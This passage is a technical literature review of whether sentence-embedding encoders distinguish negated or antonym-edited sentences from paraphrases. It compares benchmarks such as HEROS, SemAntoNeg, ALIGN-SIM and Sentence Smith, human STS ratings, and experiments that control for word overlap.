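SemAntoNeg and HEROS test many of the same encoders, and their combined results separate the effect of training data from that of the network. The table compares two versions of each network, one trained on questions and answers and one whose training included NLI. For T5, a family of Google language models of different sizes, GTR is the question-answering version and Sentence-T5 is the version trained with NLI.

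| Network | Parameters | HEROS negation, Q&A | HEROS negation, with NLI | SemAntoNeg, Q&A | SemAntoNeg, with NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpnet base | 110 million | 0.947 | 0.707 | 18% | 76% |
| T5 base | 110 million | 0.940 | 0.741 | 10% | 67% |
| T5 large | 335 million | 0.925 | 0.685 | 17% | 78% |
| T5 xl | 1.24 billion | 0.916 | 0.669 | 17% | 81% |
| T5 xxl | 4.8 billion | 0.910 | 0.662 | not tested | not tested |

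The largest T5 has more than forty times as many parameters as the smallest, but its negation score is lower by 0.03 in the question-answering series and 0.08 in the other series. Changing the training data while keeping the model size fixed lowers the score by 0.20 to 0.25. On SemAntoNeg, every question-answering encoder in the table scores below chance, and every encoder trained on NLI data scores far above it.

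The two papers disagree about how Sentence-T5 was trained. Vahtola and colleagues class it as general-purpose and write that nobody had fine-tuned it for a specific objective, which would make its 81% hard to explain. Chiang and colleagues list question-answer pairs and NLI as its training data, and the encoder's developers confirm this. In *Sentence-T5*, Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2021) describe two stages of contrastive training, first on 2 billion question-answer pairs from community websites and then on 275,000 NLI examples, with contradictions as the negatives. Its success therefore fits the pattern for NLI encoders and is not evidence that a large language model learns to handle negation without such training.

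This training procedure also complicates the dilution argument. The data collected for Sentence-T5 contain about 7,000 question-answer pairs for every NLI example, so the NLI share is far below 0.24%, yet the encoder is among the most sensitive to negation. This may be because Sentence-T5 is trained on NLI examples last and separately, while the encoders trained on all 32 datasets get them mixed with the other data.

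Some of Vahtola and colleagues' scores support this reading. Judging by their names, three encoders built on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, were trained in successive stages. The one trained only on NLI scored 81.2%. The one with a second stage, on human similarity ratings, scored 76.5%, and the one with a third, on duplicate questions from Quora, scored 67.2%. The large RoBERTa encoder's score fell from 93.6% to 82.4% with the added stage on similarity ratings. Later training on other data seems to undo part of what the encoders learned from NLI.

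The choice of pooling method made little difference once an encoder had been trained on NLI. BERT-base scored 83.7% with the marker token, 83.3% with the average of all tokens and 80.8% with the largest value in each coordinate. For BERT-large, the scores varied by only one point. This is evidence against the idea that averaging itself hides negation in a transformer. It is consistent with the point that "not" can change the vectors of all the other words before the encoder averages them.

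Architecture still matters among the smallest encoders. The paraphrase encoders built on MiniLM, a family of small transformers, had HEROS negation scores of 0.771 with twelve layers, 0.812 with six and 0.901 with three. The three-layer version ranked negations above synonyms even though its training data included NLI, and it was also the encoder that got just one SemAntoNeg item right. Chiang and colleagues suspect that it has too few parameters and too short an embedding, but the number of layers is a better candidate, since "not" can affect the other words again at each layer. In their own list of model sizes, two other paraphrase encoders have fewer parameters (11 and 14.5 million, against 17 million), yet these scored 0.745 and 0.689. The larger MiniLM versions also have embeddings of the same length as the three-layer one.

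How an encoder is trained also matters. Two RoBERTa-base encoders trained on NLI scored 89.5% and 79.6% on SemAntoNeg. Two versions of a paraphrase encoder built on DistilRoBERTa scored 19.4% and 68.4%, and the second was trained on many more examples. These comparisons use previously released encoders, which rarely differed only in their training data. But the effect of NLI appears across several networks and training methods, and it is much larger than the effect of any difference in size or pooling among the larger encoders.

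None of this shows up in an encoder's average score on standard similarity datasets. Chiang and colleagues point to a large RoBERTa encoder trained on all 32 datasets and a DistilRoBERTa encoder trained on paraphrases. The two averaged 81.07 and 81.12 on the similarity datasets, but their negation scores in HEROS were 0.884 and 0.734.

### Comparisons with full paraphrases

HEROS and the rabbit triplets compare a reversal with a one-word synonym swap, but people usually restate things more freely. *ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used full paraphrases from three public datasets. It compared each sentence with its paraphrase and with a copy in which an antonym replaced one verb or adjective. Subtracting the antonym copy's cosine similarity from the paraphrase's gives a positive number if the encoder ranks the two correctly.

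They tested five older sentence encoders, including InferSent and SimCSE, and eight large language models or embeddings derived from them, including one from OpenAI. For the older encoders, most of the differences lay between −0.3 and 0, so the antonym version was usually closer to the original. The language models mostly failed too, and only LLaMA-2 showed some ability to tell the two apart.

InferSent failed this test even though it had got 91% of the rabbit triplets right. The two tests use different kinds of reversal, so they are not strictly comparable, but the harder comparison sentence probably explains much of the change. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar drop when they replaced the synonym version with a clause taken from the original. For "Octel said the purchase was expected", the clause is "The purchase was expected". InferSent put the clause closer than the negation to the original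 sentence in only 18% of cases. It is debatable whether the clause should be closer, since what Octel said may not be true, but the result shows how much accuracy depends on the sentence compared with the negation.

One of ALIGN-SIM's three datasets consists of Quora questions, and substituting an antonym does not always change the information needed to answer a question. For example, "Is this legal?" and "Is this illegal?" call for the same information. ALIGN-SIM also acknowledges that some of its supposed paraphrases were not true paraphrases. Both problems make encoders look worse than they are, although the results were similar on the other two datasets.

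In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) tested how the same models embed synonyms, antonyms, negations and paraphrases. They had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences based on a set of 1,200 words, and they reported the average angle between the embeddings of each original sentence and its variants. A wider angle means less similarity.

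| Model | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 18.1° | 27.2° | 38.5° | 42.6° |
| SimCSE | 9.4° | 21.0° | 26.8° | 26.2° |
| LLaMA-3 | 12.4° | 17.0° | 21.8° | 27.2° |
| LLaMA-2 | 12.9° | 16.8° | 22.8° | 26.4° |
| Mistral | 11.2° | 14.9° | 19.7° | 25.9° |
| OLMo | 13.8° | 18.7° | 24.5° | 31.2° |
| OpenELM | 8.6° | 9.9° | 13.0° | 20.1° |

All seven models put the synonym version closest to the original sentence. All seven also put the antonym version closer than the paraphrase. The negated version was closer than the paraphrase in every model except SimCSE, where the paraphrase was closer by only about half a degree. These models seem to separate opposite meanings from a synonym swap to some degree, but not from a paraphrase.

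The bottom five models in the table are generative language models, and the team took their embeddings from the last layer. These models' results may not carry over to encoders that started as language models and then had contrastive training. Claude wrote the variants, so a "negation" may differ from its original by more than one word. That could explain why negations moved the embeddings further than antonyms did.

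### Newer encoders

Minimal-pair evidence on the encoders of 2026 is more limited. *ALEE* (2026) uses English minimal pairs to extend the method to other languages, and it covers encoders including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, EmbeddingGemma and jina-embeddings-v5. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negated sentences with "fuzzed" ones, whose wording changes but whose meaning should not. Some embeddings separate the two groups well, while others place the negated sentences closer to the original than they place the fuzzed ones. The separation gets worse as sentences get longer, as expected from the arithmetic of averaging.

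*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from SONAR, a multilingual sentence encoder, using a 44-word sentence about grants that begins "However, additional funding may be available". Changing "may be" to "may very well be" gave a cosine of 0.96 with the original, and negating the sentence gave 0.98. If a sentence's vector were the average of its word vectors, and the 44 words were all different, with vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, adding two words would give 0.98 and adding one would give 0.99. SONAR's scores are close to these predictions, which depend only on the number of words added. As with the polar bear sentence, though, the word "may" means that the original and its negation can both be true.

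### The missing comparison in HEROS

Every altered sentence in HEROS keeps nearly all of the original's words, so the dataset is good for comparing how an encoder ranks different small edits. This is also why the effect of NLI training is so clear. HEROS therefore has no free paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change most of the words. Negations score 0.707 on average with the mpnet encoder trained on paraphrases and NLI, but we can't tell from HEROS whether a free paraphrase would score higher or lower.

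SemAntoNeg partly separates meaning from word overlap, since its right answers share fewer words with the input than its wrong answers do. NLI encoders succeed on it, which shows that shared words do not always outweigh meaning, at least in sentences of a few words. ALIGN-SIM and the 2025 comparison include full paraphrases, but the sentences that change the meaning usually have high overlap with the original, while those that preserve it usually have low overlap. When the reversed sentence scores higher than the paraphrase, the embedding may not reflect the reversal, or it may reflect it but be affected more by the shared words. Frias argues that distinguishing these explanations requires a test with all four combinations of high or low overlap and same or opposite meaning.

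## Comparisons with human similarity ratings

HEROS has no target scores for a sentence and its negation, but human ratings can serve as one standard. Semantic textual similarity (STS) datasets contain sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, and researchers use them to test and sometimes train encoders. If people rate a sentence and its negation as fairly similar, an encoder that gives the pair a high cosine similarity is partly reproducing human judgment.

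### The STS scale

Agirre, Cer and colleagues (2012), in *SemEval-2012 Task 6*, created the first STS dataset for SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing. They defined similarity as the degree to which two texts are equivalent in meaning, and described each point on a scale from 0 to 5. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, give the descriptions with an example of each:

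| Rating | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | completely equivalent | a bird is "bathing in the sink", or "washing itself in the water basin" |
| 4 | mostly equivalent, but unimportant details differ | two boys play video games, with or without the detail "on a couch" |
| 3 | roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing | John is "a witness but not a suspect", or "not a suspect anymore" |
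| 2 | not equivalent, but some details are the same | "They flew out of the nest in groups", and "They flew into the nest together" |
| 1 | not equivalent, but on the same topic | a woman plays the violin, and a young lady enjoys listening to the guitar |
| 0 | completely dissimilar | a dog runs through snow, and a racing driver drives through mud |

Two sentences picked at random are nearly always unrelated, so Agirre and colleagues drew on existing collections, including news sentences and descriptions of short videos. They sampled pairs from bands of string similarity between 0.4 and 0.8 for the news and between 0.5 and 0.8 for the videos. The upper limit probably excluded most minimal pairs, which differ by a single word. For example, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" score 0.9 if string similarity is the share of characters that two texts have in common.

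Five people rated each pair through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and the dataset gives the average. The organisers had first rated 200 pairs themselves, and the correlation between any two organisers' ratings was 0.84 to 0.87. They later removed the ratings of anyone whose scores had a correlation below 0.5 with the organisers' scores. The average can still hide disagreement. A score of 3 may mean that everyone chose 3, or that some people rated the pair higher because of the shared topic and others rated it lower because of the contradiction.

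For the 2017 competition, Cer and colleagues took sentences from the Stanford NLI dataset, which contains many deliberate contradictions, but paired them differently so that the NLI labels could not reveal the ratings. To find pairs with some overlap in meaning, they summed the GloVe vectors of each sentence's words and compared the sums by cosine similarity. They also selected 8,628 English pairs from the 2012 to 2017 competitions to form the STS Benchmark, the source of the polar bear pair. None of these procedures was designed to collect contradictions, so the ones in the data are there largely by chance.

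### Where a negated pair belongs

None of the six rating descriptions mentions contradiction. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" are not equivalent, which seems to rule out a rating of 3 or more. They have the same subject and concern the same colour, which fits a 2. The nest example supports this because it illustrates a 2 with opposites, flying out and flying in. But a rater could regard "not" as important information that differs, and choose 3.

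Cao objects that the scale mainly measures whether two texts share a topic and doesn't account for negation. Cao reads the scale as placing a negated pair between 3 and 4, because the sentences match in topic and syntax. That is hard to reconcile with the nest example, where the sentences have the same topic and nearly the same syntax.

Comparisons with human ratings are difficult partly because similarity differs from relatedness. Cer and colleagues give the example of "night" and "day", which are highly related but not particularly similar, and note that contradictory texts can score high on relatedness. In *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, Marelli and colleagues (2014) asked people to rate relatedness. Every sentence pair in their dataset, SICK, has a relatedness rating on a five-point scale and a separate label for entailment, contradiction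 or neither. A contradictory pair can therefore have a high relatedness rating and still be labelled a contradiction.

SemEval's *Interpretable STS Annotation Guidelines*, written for a 2015 task, also separate the two judgments. Annotators matched parts of two sentences, scored each match from 0 to 5 for "similarity/relatedness", and then labeled the relation. In one example, stocks "soar" in one headline and "slump" in another. The pair gets the label "OPPO", for opposites, and a score of 4, as do "in southern Iraq" and "in northern Iraq". The guidelines reserve 3 and 4 for parts that are "very similar or closely related", as "soar" and "slump" are. Eneko Agirre helped write both these guidelines and the 2012 scale, so the contrast with the nest example probably comes from a different question rather than a different view of opposites. The scores apply to parts of sentences, so they do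 not show how people would rate the whole headlines.

*One Model to Rule them all* (2017) argues that a single similarity score does not take negation into account, and that STS therefore complements entailment. A rating of 1 or 2 on the STS scale could describe two sentences that contradict each other or two that only share a topic, so even if an encoder reproduced every rating perfectly, its scores would not show which pairs conflict.

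The kind of similarity an encoder should measure depends on its use. A search engine mostly needs relatedness, while a duplicate filter needs equivalence. Standard tests mix the two. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses a common set of seven benchmarks that combines SICK's relatedness ratings with six sets of STS ratings. An encoder gives each sentence pair only one cosine, so it cannot fit both kinds of rating where they disagree about opposites.

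### How people rated real contradictions

The STS data contain some contradictory pairs. Cer and colleagues list one among the pairs that were difficult for the best systems of 2017, and Zhelezniak and colleagues list several on which their method failed. That method compares max-pooled word vectors by rank correlation. The table gives its scores, converted to the human scale.

| First sentence | Second sentence | People | System |
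|---|---|---|---|
| A girl in water without goggles or a swimming cap | the same girl with both | 3.0 | 4.0 to 4.8 (four systems) |
| you are a christian | therefore you are not a christian | 1.4 | 4.38 |
| you should do it | you should never do it | 1.0 | 4.56 |
| it's not a good idea | it's a good idea to do both | 1.0 | 3.90 |
| chinese stocks close higher midday friday | chinese stocks open lower friday | 1.0 | 3.90 |
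| the act of beginning something new | the act of ending something | 0.8 | 3.67 |

People rated most of these pairs near 1, lower than the nest example. The swimming pair may have scored higher because the negation affects only what the girl is wearing, and both sentences still describe a girl in water. In "you should never do it", the negation reverses the whole message.

These examples show that raters can give a very low score to two sentences that share most of their words. A high score for "you should do it" and "you should never do it" is therefore an error on the STS scale, although it might be reasonable on a scale of relatedness. The examples do not show how people rate contradictions on average, because Zhelezniak and colleagues chose mostly short pairs from the five in each dataset with the largest gap between the human and system scores. If a system scores all negated pairs high,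 this method selects the ones that people rated lowest.

The same system also made the opposite mistake. People gave 4.25 to two definitions of a party, "an occasion on which people can assemble for social interaction and entertainment" and "festive social event, celebration", but the system gave them 1.33. It ranked this near-paraphrase far below the pair containing "you should never do it", as one would expect from averaging word vectors.

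Such errors had little effect on a system's result in the competition, because a handful of contradictions hardly changes a correlation calculated over the 250 pairs in the English test. The four systems that overrated the swimming pair still had correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 with the human ratings. A fifth system gave the pair 0.1, which is even further from the human rating of 3.0.

### Biomedical sentences

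Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, tested encoders on deliberate contradictions. They started from BIOSSES, 100 sentence pairs from biomedical articles that five experts had each rated from 0 (no relation) to 4 (equivalent). They trained several older kinds of encoder on 1.7 million articles and compared the encoders' cosine similarities with the ratings. The best encoder, PV-DM, had a correlation of 0.819 with the experts' ratings. It learns a vector for a text by using that vector and the preceding words to predict the next word. PV-DBOW, a variant that learns the vector by predicting words drawn at random from the text, reached 0.804. Sent2vec, which builds a sentence's vector from vectors for words and short word sequences, reached 0.798. Jaccard overlap alone reached 0.751.

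BIOSSES has few contradictions, because its pairs come from sentences that cite the same or different articles. The team therefore created contradictory pairs by editing sentences from the dataset. They negated 13 sentences, for example changing "Rip1 was reported to interact with rip3" to "Rip1 was reported to not interact with rip3". In seven others, they replaced a key word with an antonym, such as "induces" with "inhibits". They compared the average cosines of the edited pairs with those of the 11 original pairs that the experts had rated 3.5 or higher.

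| Encoder | Highly similar pairs (11) | Negated pairs (13) | Antonym pairs (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent2vec | 0.706 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| PV-DM | 0.652 | 0.930 | 0.968 |
| PV-DBOW | 0.568 | 0.936 | 0.960 |
| Skip-thoughts | 0.899 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| fastText CBOW | 0.938 | 0.945 | 0.976 |
| fastText skip-gram | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.989 |

All six encoders scored contradictions higher on average than pairs that experts considered nearly equivalent. The gap was more than 0.2 for PV-DM, PV-DBOW and sent2vec, the three encoders whose scores correlated best with the experts' ratings. An encoder can therefore correlate well with human ratings and still handle contradictions badly, at least when the rated pairs include so few of them.

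Because the samples are very small, Blagec and colleagues did not test for statistical significance, and they call the results preliminary. The experts never rated the edited pairs, so the comparison depends on the team's expectation that contradictions should score lower, which is reasonable on a scale of equivalence. These encoders were not trained on labelled contradictions, so the results provide little evidence about the NLI-trained encoders that did well on SemAntoNeg.

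Word overlap could account for the whole pattern. The Rip1 sentence and its negation share 7 of their 8 distinct words, a Jaccard overlap of 0.875. In one of the pairs that the experts rated 4, both sentences report increased levels of the molecule miR-146a in cervical cancer, but they share only 6 of 18 distinct words, an overlap of 0.33.

### BERT and edit distance

Shared words are a fair guide to similar meaning in ordinary sentence pairs. In the 2017 competition, a baseline that only checked which words occurred in each sentence had an average correlation of 0.54 with human ratings, and would have placed 23rd among 44 entries. A good encoder should therefore give somewhat higher scores to pairs with similar wording. Li and colleagues measured whether BERT does this too much.

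One comparison used the 1,500 sentence pairs in the validation set of the STS Benchmark. Edit distance had a rank correlation (multiplied by 100) of −24.61 with human ratings and −50.49 with the cosine between averaged token vectors from BERT, which was not trained further. The correlations are negative because pairs that need more edits tend to get lower similarity scores. An encoder that ordered the pairs exactly as people did would also have a correlation of −24.61, so BERT's similarity is about twice as strongly correlated with edit distance as human judgment is.

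BERT's excess could in principle reflect similarity in meaning, since sentences with similar wording tend to have similar meanings. BERT's cosines had a correlation of 59.30 with the human ratings. A partial correlation calculated from the three published correlations estimates how closely BERT's cosines follow edit distance among pairs with the same human rating. It is about −46, so most of the link between BERT's scores and wording remains after controlling for meaning as people rated it.

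Li and colleagues also trained a reversible function, called a flow, to spread BERT's embeddings more evenly through the space. The training used no human ratings. Afterwards the correlation with edit distance was −28.01, close to the human figure, and the correlation with human ratings rose to 74.09. The partial correlation falls to about −15. Unlike the baseline correction for anisotropy, the flow can change the order of the scores. Since it is reversible, it adds no information about the sentences, so BERT's embeddings must already have contained information that plain cosine similarity reflected poorly.

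These results concern wording in general rather than negation. Li and colleagues suggest that BERT may fail on "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant", but report no scores for the pair. Most pairs with a small edit distance in the STS Benchmark are not opposites, so an encoder could match the human correlation while getting most of the opposites wrong. Edit distance also tends to grow with sentence length, so some of the correlation may reflect length rather than shared words.

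### Negations compared with rated pairs

Cao used the STS Benchmark to compare negations with sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For every pair in the training set, software negated the first sentence or removed an existing negation. Cao then compared the cosine between the two original sentences with the cosine between the first sentence and its negation. Both cosines come from the same encoder, so its baseline does not affect which one is larger.

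Cao divided the pairs into five bands by human rating. Averaged over the encoders, the negation was closer than the partner in 99.27% of pairs rated between 0 and 1. The next two bands gave similar results. The negation was closer in 51.57% of pairs rated between 3 and 4, while the partner was closer in 77.25% of pairs rated between 4 and 5.

The encoders' result for the lowest band is reasonable, because "The horse is not white" is more similar to "The horse is white" than a sentence about a racing driver is, and it probably deserves at least a 1 on the STS scale. Mistakes become likely only in the higher bands. In the fourth band, the negation and the partner sentence are about equally likely to have the higher cosine, which suggests that the encoders score a negation about as high as a partner that people rated between 3 and 4. People rated the contradictions listed earlier between 0.8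 and 3.0. If those ratings are at all typical, the encoders overrate negations by a point or more on the five-point scale. Cao concludes that the encoders give topic and syntax more weight than negation, and proposes re-weighting the coordinates of the embedding for tasks where negation matters.

The polar bear pair, which has a human rating of 4.8, is harder than most pairs in the top band. Most encoders failed on it, but across the whole band they usually got the order right, failing in nearly one comparison in four.

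Cao's comparison has the same weakness as Blagec and colleagues' comparison. A negated sentence keeps nearly all the words of the original, while a sentence that people rated for similarity to the original usually does not. Polarity (whether a sentence affirms or denies something) therefore changes together with word overlap, and either may cause a failure.

The successes in the top band are easier to interpret than the failures. In the pair about two boys playing video games, the partner has a word overlap of 0.6 with the longer sentence, while adding "not" to that sentence would give 0.9. An encoder that places such a partner closer than the negation must be responding to something other than word overlap, most likely meaning. The failures remain ambiguous because Cao's test has no sentences that reverse the meaning in different words, such as "That mare is jet black" for "The horse is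 white".

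## Experiments that hold word overlap constant

Reversals usually share more words with the original than restatements do. In the instructions that Frias assembled, the average Jaccard overlap with the original was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for restatements. Overlap is therefore a confound, because it varies with the factor under study.

Frias argues that intending to avoid the confound is not enough to remove it, because speakers negate a sentence by adding to it rather than composing a new one. Frias's first corpus, written by hand, had this problem. Within the same overlap group, one kind of pair had an average overlap of 0.721 and the other 0.520.

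In some datasets, by contrast, sentences with similar meanings tend to share more words. *Evaluation of Unsupervised Compositional Representations* (2018) found that news sentence pairs in the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus were more likely to be paraphrases when they shared more words. Vahtola and colleagues note that contradictions in NLI data also tend to share few words. An encoder that measured only shared words would score well on such data and very badly on a negation test.

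### A test with all four combinations

An experiment that separates the effects of wording and meaning needs four kinds of sentence pair, combining the same or opposite meaning with high or low word overlap. The table pairs the instruction "Lock the back door before you leave tonight" with one invented variant of each kind and gives the cosines from an imaginary encoder. In this encoder, high overlap adds 0.30 to the cosine and having the same meaning adds 0.05.

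| Variant | Meaning | Jaccard overlap | Imaginary cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt the back door before you leave tonight | same | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Unlock the back door before you leave tonight | opposite | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Secure the rear entrance when going out this evening | same | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Unbolt the rear entrance when going out this evening | opposite | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Between variants with equal word overlap, the encoder always scores the one with the same meaning higher. But a typical test would probably include only the "Unlock" and "Secure" variants, which differ in overlap as well as meaning. The encoder scores "Unlock" 0.90 and "Secure" 0.65, so it would appear to rate opposites as more similar than paraphrases. If pairs with the same meaning are the positive cases, the AUROC is 1 when overlap is matched and 0 when only these two variants are compared.

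An encoder that measured only word overlap would also score 0 in the natural comparison, but it would score 0.5 in the matched comparison because every pair would tie. The natural comparison therefore does not distinguish an encoder that ignores meaning from one that represents meaning but gives more weight to wording.

### What nine encoder configurations did

Frias built a corpus of 80 pairs this way. It covers two tasks, each with ten original texts and four variants of each. One task concerns whether two hypotheses agree, and the other whether a rewritten instruction keeps a constraint. A language model generated the variants, and Frias matched their overlap without running any encoder, so that encoder scores could not influence the choice of sentences. The nine configurations come from seven models, because some reuse a model with a different text prefix or a shorter embedding.

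When Frias compared only high-overlap reversals with low-overlap restatements, as would happen in a naturally written test, the AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.040 in the other five. When Frias compared pairs within the same overlap group, the same configurations scored between 0.440 and 0.815, with a median of 0.740 for the hypotheses and 0.728 for the constraints.

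Because the corpus is small, an encoder that guessed would score anywhere between about 0.32 and 0.68 in 95% of such matched tests, assuming the pairs were independent. The typical configuration scored above this range. A version of nomic-embed-text-v1.5 with shortened embeddings, which a working system used, scored within it, at 0.535 and 0.440. The full-length embeddings scored 0.490 and 0.550, so shortening alone does not explain the low scores.

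The most direct comparison is between a reversal and a paraphrase that both share most of their words with the original. On this comparison, the two strongest configurations, from the bge and mxbai models, scored 0.900 and 0.895 on the hypotheses and 0.790 and 0.820 on the constraints. These encoders can evidently detect a reversal when word overlap is held constant. However, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.900 score runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons of this kind were clearly above chance.

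Frias also tested how well cosine separates high overlap from low overlap when the meaning relation stays the same. Every configuration scored between 0.975 and 1.000, partly because the two groups differed so much in Jaccard overlap, by about 0.64 to 0.68. Splitting each group at its own median reduced the difference to between 0.08 and 0.16, and the scores fell to between 0.62 and 0.93, with medians of about 0.72 and 0.74 for the two tasks. A small difference in overlap was about as easy to detect from the cosine as a complete reversal of meaning.

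Each cell has ten pairs, so the exact scores and the ranking of the encoders could easily change on another corpus. One model wrote the pairs under one person's direction, mostly as short software and clinical instructions, and one person labelled them. The gap between the natural and matched comparisons is much harder to attribute to chance. Even in a test that allows for several pairs sharing an original, the probability of a perfect inversion by chance is about 0.002. Frias found the same pattern in two older corpora from the project, with an AUROC of 0.000 for eight pairs against eight and 0.267 for 30 against ten.

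### Why no single cut-off works

Many applications treat two texts as equivalent if their cosine similarity exceeds a fixed cut-off. For the imaginary encoder, a cut-off of 0.925 separates the high-overlap variants correctly, and one of 0.625 separates the low-overlap variants. Neither cut-off works for both sets, because at 0.925 the application rejects "Secure the rear entrance", and at 0.625 it accepts "Unlock the back door".

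Balanced accuracy averages the share of equivalent pairs that a cut-off accepts and the share of opposite pairs that it rejects. With all four variants, either cut-off gives 0.75, while using the right cut-off for each overlap group would give 1. If only the two natural variants occur in the application, no cut-off scores above 0.5, because any cut-off that accepts "Secure" also accepts "Unlock".

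In Frias's experiment, the best cut-off differed between the overlap groups by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Using one cut-off for both groups lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15. An application could compute the overlap and adjust for it, but when Frias fitted a rule of this kind to the corpus, it did little better than guessing on separately written texts.

### Rereading the earlier comparisons

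The confound misled Frias twice during the study, even though the corpus was meant to expose it. Frias compared how far reversals and restatements move an embedding away from the original. Across nine configurations and 20 originals, the reversal moved it less in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. Frias briefly treated this as a main finding and drew from it a second claim about the size of the movements. A review by language model agents then showed that the reversals in this comparison had high word overlap with the originals, while the restatements had low overlap. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements in 29 of 36 comparisons.

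The polar bear example, the edited biomedical sentences of Blagec and colleagues and the ALIGN-SIM tests all compare a lightly edited sentence that reverses the original's meaning with a freely worded paraphrase. So does *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023), which tested five encoders on three datasets and found that the antonym version tended to be closer to the original sentence than the paraphrase was. These results show that shared wording can outweigh a reversal, but the embedding may still contain some trace of the reversal.

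HEROS is less exposed to the problem because its synonym and antonym versions each replace one word. In a sentence of 14 different words, both versions have an overlap of 13/15, or 0.87, with the original. This is effectively the high-overlap half of Frias's design, but with 1,000 sentences instead of ten or twenty. Even the mpnet encoder trained on questions and answers correctly scored synonyms above antonyms. It scored negations slightly above synonyms, but adding "not" leaves an overlap of 14/15, or 0.93, so the higher overlap may explain some of the difference.

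Unmatched comparisons still matter in practice. A duplicate filter has to handle texts as people write them, and if reversals are usually small edits and restatements usually are not, the filter will confuse the two whatever the embedding contains. Frias audited a deployed check that failed in this way. However, the link between edit size and meaning is stronger in some collections than in others. In one set of rewritten instructions, the faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 with the originals, and in another, 0.06 to 0.79.

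### Changing the overlap of the paraphrase

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) provides larger, independent evidence from 29 encoders. Its software converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph and generates a new sentence from it. For example, it turned "you need to get somebody like Warren" into "you don't need to get somebody like Warren". Other changes swap in an antonym, exchange two roles, remove a detail or use a broader term. The team kept a changed sentence only if an NLI model was more than 90% confident that it contradicted the original. Two people checked 200 of these sentences, and each judged that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

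Each changed sentence is compared with a true paraphrase of the original. The paraphrases either come from PAWS, a dataset built to have very similar wording, or were written by ChatGPT. Their average Jaccard overlap with the originals is 0.90 for PAWS and 0.40 for ChatGPT. The table gives the AUROC for six of the encoders.

| Encoder | Paraphrase overlap 0.90 | Paraphrase overlap 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
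| Sentence-T5 large | 0.946 | 0.786 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.947 | 0.686 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.896 | 0.680 |
| GTR-T5 large | 0.839 | 0.574 |
| LaBSE | 0.959 | 0.536 |
| Komninos | 0.868 | 0.362 |

All 29 encoders did worse with the freely worded paraphrases. The drop was smallest for Sentence-T5, at 0.16, and largest for Komninos, at 0.51. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, had the best score in the first column but scored close to chance in the second. Someone who used only one of the datasets could conclude either that LaBSE handles changes of meaning very well or that it hardly detects them.

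The Komninos encoder averages static word vectors, so its scores depend mostly on which words two sentences contain. Its score of 0.868 in the first column suggests that shared words favour the right answer there, presumably because the paraphrases share more words with the originals than the changed sentences do. In the second column, shared words favour the wrong answer. An encoder's score with equal overlap would therefore probably lie between its two columns. Frias's matched scores of 0.79 and 0.90 for a bge model fall between the 0.686 and 0.947 here.

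Training data has an effect at both levels of overlap. Sentence-T5, whose training ended with NLI, beats GTR, the question-answering encoder built on the same network, by 0.11 in the first column and 0.21 in the second. The NLI filter selects clear contradictions, which might give Sentence-T5 an advantage, so Li, Michail and colleagues repeated the test with changed sentences that the NLI model had rated as probably neutral. Sentence-T5 still came first, and the encoder rankings from the two tests had a correlation of 0.91.

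Antonyms and negations caused the most errors. An encoder scored the changed sentence at least as high as the paraphrase in 31% of cases with an antonym and 29% with a negation, but in only 9% with a broader term. The drop between the columns may not be due to overlap alone, because the two paraphrase sources also differ in subject matter and style.

### Equal edits and the clues they leave

Another approach is to match the size of the edit. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* inserts either "not" or an article such as "the" at a random place in a sentence. It measures how much the cosines of the two groups overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. On very short Dutch descriptions of skills, a Dutch version of BERT scored 0.02 and LaBSE scored 0.20. On English web sentences of all lengths, LaBSE scored 0.56.

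Separation on this test is weak evidence that an encoder represents negation. TF-IDF, a method that counts words and gives rarer ones more weight, scored 0.30 on the Dutch descriptions, better than four of the six neural models. It doesn't represent how "not" changes a sentence, so its score can only reflect how common the inserted words are. Inserting "not" at random also produces many ungrammatical sentences, and an encoder may be responding to the bad grammar.

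Matching the number of shared words can leave other clues as well. Yu and Ettinger (2020), in *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers*, compared embeddings of short phrases with human judgments of similarity. The two agreed well, but substantially less once word overlap was controlled. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* (2021), they fine-tuned models on paraphrase data in which both paraphrases and non-paraphrases have high overlap. This did not help and tended to make the results worse, partly because the distance between swapped words in a pair indicated the correct label, so a model could learn that distance instead of the meaning.

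The same caution applies to the door example, where Jaccard overlap treats "Bolt" and "Unlock" as equally different from "Lock". An encoder may split "Unlock" into pieces that include "lock", which would bring the opposite instruction closer to the original.

*Comparison and Combination of Sentence Embeddings Derived from Different Supervision Signals* (2022) grouped STS sentence pairs, which people had rated for similarity, by their Dice coefficient. This is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both sentences. DefSent, an encoder trained on dictionary definitions, did better than the NLI-trained Sentence-BERT on pairs with few words in common. An encoder's overall score can therefore hide differences in how well it does at different levels of overlap.

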